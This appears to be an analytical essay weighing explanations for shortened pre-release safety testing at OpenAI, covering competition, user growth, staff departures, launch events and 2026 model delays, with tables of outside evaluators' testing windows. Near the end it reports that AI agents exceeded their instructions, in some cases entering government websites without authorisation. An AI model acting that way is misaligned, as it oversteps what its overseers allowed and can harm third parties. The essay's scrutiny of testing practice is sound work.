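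User numbers had become an important measure at OpenAI well before the update. The company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, when it still had a long technical lead. If the pursuit of users led to shorter testing, OpenAI would rush work even with a wide lead, which fits William Saunders's complaint that safety work was hurried to meet shipping dates. It would also take shortcuts in updates that do little for its rank in capability, such as a friendlier personality.

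But companies compete for users as well as for capability. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over what he called the greatest competitive pressure OpenAI had ever faced. One of his goals was to increase daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. It is hard to call that pressure to grow independent of rivals. OpenAI was also sometimes willing to accept a commercial cost. It made GPT-5 less flattering than GPT-4o, and some users complained that they had lost a friend.

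### Staff departures and the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, partly over concerns about his leadership and candour, and reinstated him within about a week after a staff revolt. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Murati and Sutskever had also questioned whether he should lead the company. Three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo told the magazine that people trying to publish research on AI risks felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff gained influence.

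On this explanation, OpenAI's testing got shorter because fewer people were left who could insist on more time. The dates fit this explanation and the neck-and-neck hypothesis equally well, so timing alone can't show which is right. GPT-4 came before the crisis and GPT-4o after it, but Anthropic also overtook GPT-4 only about three months after Altman's return.

Earlier and later events are evidence against the departures being the main cause. OpenAI's internal checks already had gaps when ChatGPT launched and Bing was tested in India, both about a year before the crisis. Kokotajlo's worries about the culture also began before the crisis. After GPT-4o, the anonymous member of the preparedness team told the *Washington Post* (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that top executives fully supported the team, although someone in his position might have been reluctant to say otherwise. By August 2025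 Leike, Sutskever, Murati and Brundage had all left, yet GPT-5 had far more outside testing than any OpenAI model in the year before it.

### Launch events

A fixed event can shorten testing because its date will not move if the model is late. If events were the main cause, most rushed testing would happen just before them. Google's conference in May 2024 is the only scheduled event that anyone has linked to a shortened test, and no such event explains o3's shortened testing. Even in May 2024, the event required only a demonstration, as the delay of the voice feature showed.

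Companies may also time their releases to their rivals' launches. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Some overlap will happen by chance. If three rivals each launched at random once every nine weeks on average, at least one would launch in any given week about 30 percent of the time. All three would do so only about once in 700 weeks, but companies plan around the same calendar, and early September is a natural time to launch after the summer. A launch timed to beat a rival would be a sign of competition, not a separate cause of shorter testing.

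### What the reported cases leave out

People learned about the testing of GPT-4o and o3 because somebody complained to a journalist. Releases that drew no complaints are mostly missing from the public record, so it is hard to know whether these two had unusually little testing time or just had testers who were more unhappy than usual. The list that miclchen compiled from companies' own documents gives some idea of what happened with other releases.

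| Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

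Outside testers across the industry normally get short testing windows, most of them as short as the ones that drew press coverage, so a short window in a close race is weak evidence that the race caused it. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Charnock and colleagues write that external evaluators still get days rather than weeks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that they seldom get access more than a few weeks before launch.

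The same problem affects the gap between OpenAI and its rivals. Since Anthropic overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, almost every major release has come out when a rival was close. If that were true of nine releases in ten, three releases chosen at random would all have a close rival 73 percent of the time, even if rivals had no effect on testing. Showing an effect requires a comparison with releases from when OpenAI's lead was wide, and GPT-4 is the only one of those with a well-documented testing period.

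Most of the complaints also concern OpenAI. That may mean OpenAI tests less carefully than Anthropic, but it could also mean that more of its former employees talk to reporters. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested at "fairly short notice". Public reports by outside evaluators are not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

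From 2023 to 2025, rivals drew closer while OpenAI automated more tests, released models more often, gained hundreds of millions of users and lost safety staff. Any of these changes would shorten testing over time, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect of a developer's rank is just as hard to isolate, because the table has no well-documented case of a developer that was clearly behind and rushed its testing.

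Even the length of testing is uncertain. GPT-4's six months and GPT-4o's one week cover different kinds of work. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening its safeguards, but not how many people did this or how many hours they worked. As miclchen points out, an evaluator that receives a model seven days before launch may not have seven days to test it. The fairest comparison is between outside experts' access to each model before launch, and that access fell less sharply than the contrast between "months" and "days" suggests.

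### The 2026 delays as a test

The events of 2026 are the hardest for every explanation to account for. The suspected causes of short testing were still present, and most were stronger than before, yet OpenAI delayed one flagship model and cancelled another.

| Explanation | Prediction for 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Neck-and-neck race | No voluntary delay | Delayed Astra by up to 27 days, but gave some outsiders only days |
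| Automation and experience | Shorter testing than before | Automated heavily and still took more than 27 days |
| Smaller releases | Long testing for Astra, little for GPT-6.1 | Tested Astra at length itself, and tested GPT-6.1 enough to reject it |
| Revenue and user growth | No delay just before a share sale | Delayed one model and cancelled another |
| Weaker internal resistance | Less caution after more departures | Took more care than in 2024 or 2025 |
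| Launch events | GPT-6.1 ready for the developer conference | Cancelled it the day before |

The explanation that testing was shorter because releases were smaller fits the evidence best, since Astra was a large step and got a long internal test. But it does not explain why Apollo had only three days with such a model. It also depends on GPT-6.1 being a minor release, whereas Gangwar reported that people expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

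Weaker internal resistance is a poor explanation for shorter testing. By August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI had lost Johannes Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman suggested that the departures frightened the company into slowing down, and a company about to sell shares might also slow down to avoid accidents. Both accounts are plausible, but if departures or investors can cause either haste or delay, they don't help predict which will occur.

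The developer conference was a weaker constraint than it looks, because the model was not due until October. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that OpenAI still had other announcements to make there.

Whether OpenAI had a specific warning is a better guide to what it did in close races. It delayed Astra after a breach and a test result that it could not explain away. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1. That pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. The warning about GPT-6.1 came from the company's own tests.

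After Astra's test result, OpenAI applied the existing critical threshold in its Preparedness Framework and slowed down. It could have changed the rules instead, as it was already rewriting the framework in August, most of which dated from 2023.

OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model suggests that the company did not need an accident to make it wait. In July 2025, Altman postponed the release for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, the second delay that summer, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. OpenAI was in a close race then too, but no developer can recall a model's files once people have downloaded them, so a mistake would have been permanent.

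The staff who objected to the schedule for GPT-4o mostly expected the model to pass. They lacked time but had no alarming result to show their managers, and OpenAI kept to its date. Testers had a vague doubt about the GPT-4o update but no failed test, and OpenAI released it. A company that delays a release only for a specific warning relies on its testers to find one, and they are less likely to do so in only a few days.
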